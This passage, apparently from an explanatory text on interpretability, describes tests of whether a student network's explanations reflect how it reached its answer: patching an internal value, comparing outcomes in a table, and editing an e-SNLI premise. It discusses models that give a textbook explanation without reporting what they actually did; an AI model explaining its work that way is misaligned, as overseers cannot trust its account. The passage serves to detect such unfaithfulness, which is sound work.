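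In a stricter test, the experimenter would change an internal value from 165 to 170 before the answer and see what the student answers. In a second run, the experimenter would make the same change but supply "149" as the answer, so that any change in the explanation could not come from reading a different answer.

| What changes | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| The answer becomes 154, and the explanation gives the area as 170 | The student derived the answer, and its explanation uses the same stored value |
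| Only the answer | The student derived the answer; its explanation works out the area again but still describes the derivation correctly |
| Only the explanation | The student had prepared the value for its explanation and reached the answer some other way |
| Neither | The network does not use the value stored at that position |

Testing the student on one problem isn't enough, because a standard explanation may match its method by chance. If a student sometimes multiplies 11 by 15 and sometimes adds 150 and 15, its explanations should change with the method. If it always writes the textbook multiplication, it has learned to give the usual explanation rather than report what it did.

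An easier test needs no access to the network's internals. An explanation implies which changes to the question should change the answer. In the e-SNLI example, the stick matters because the adult is holding it. If the premise instead describes an adult looking at a stick, "contradiction" no longer follows. A student that still answers "contradiction" was probably relying on something its explanation left out, such as the word "empty-handed".
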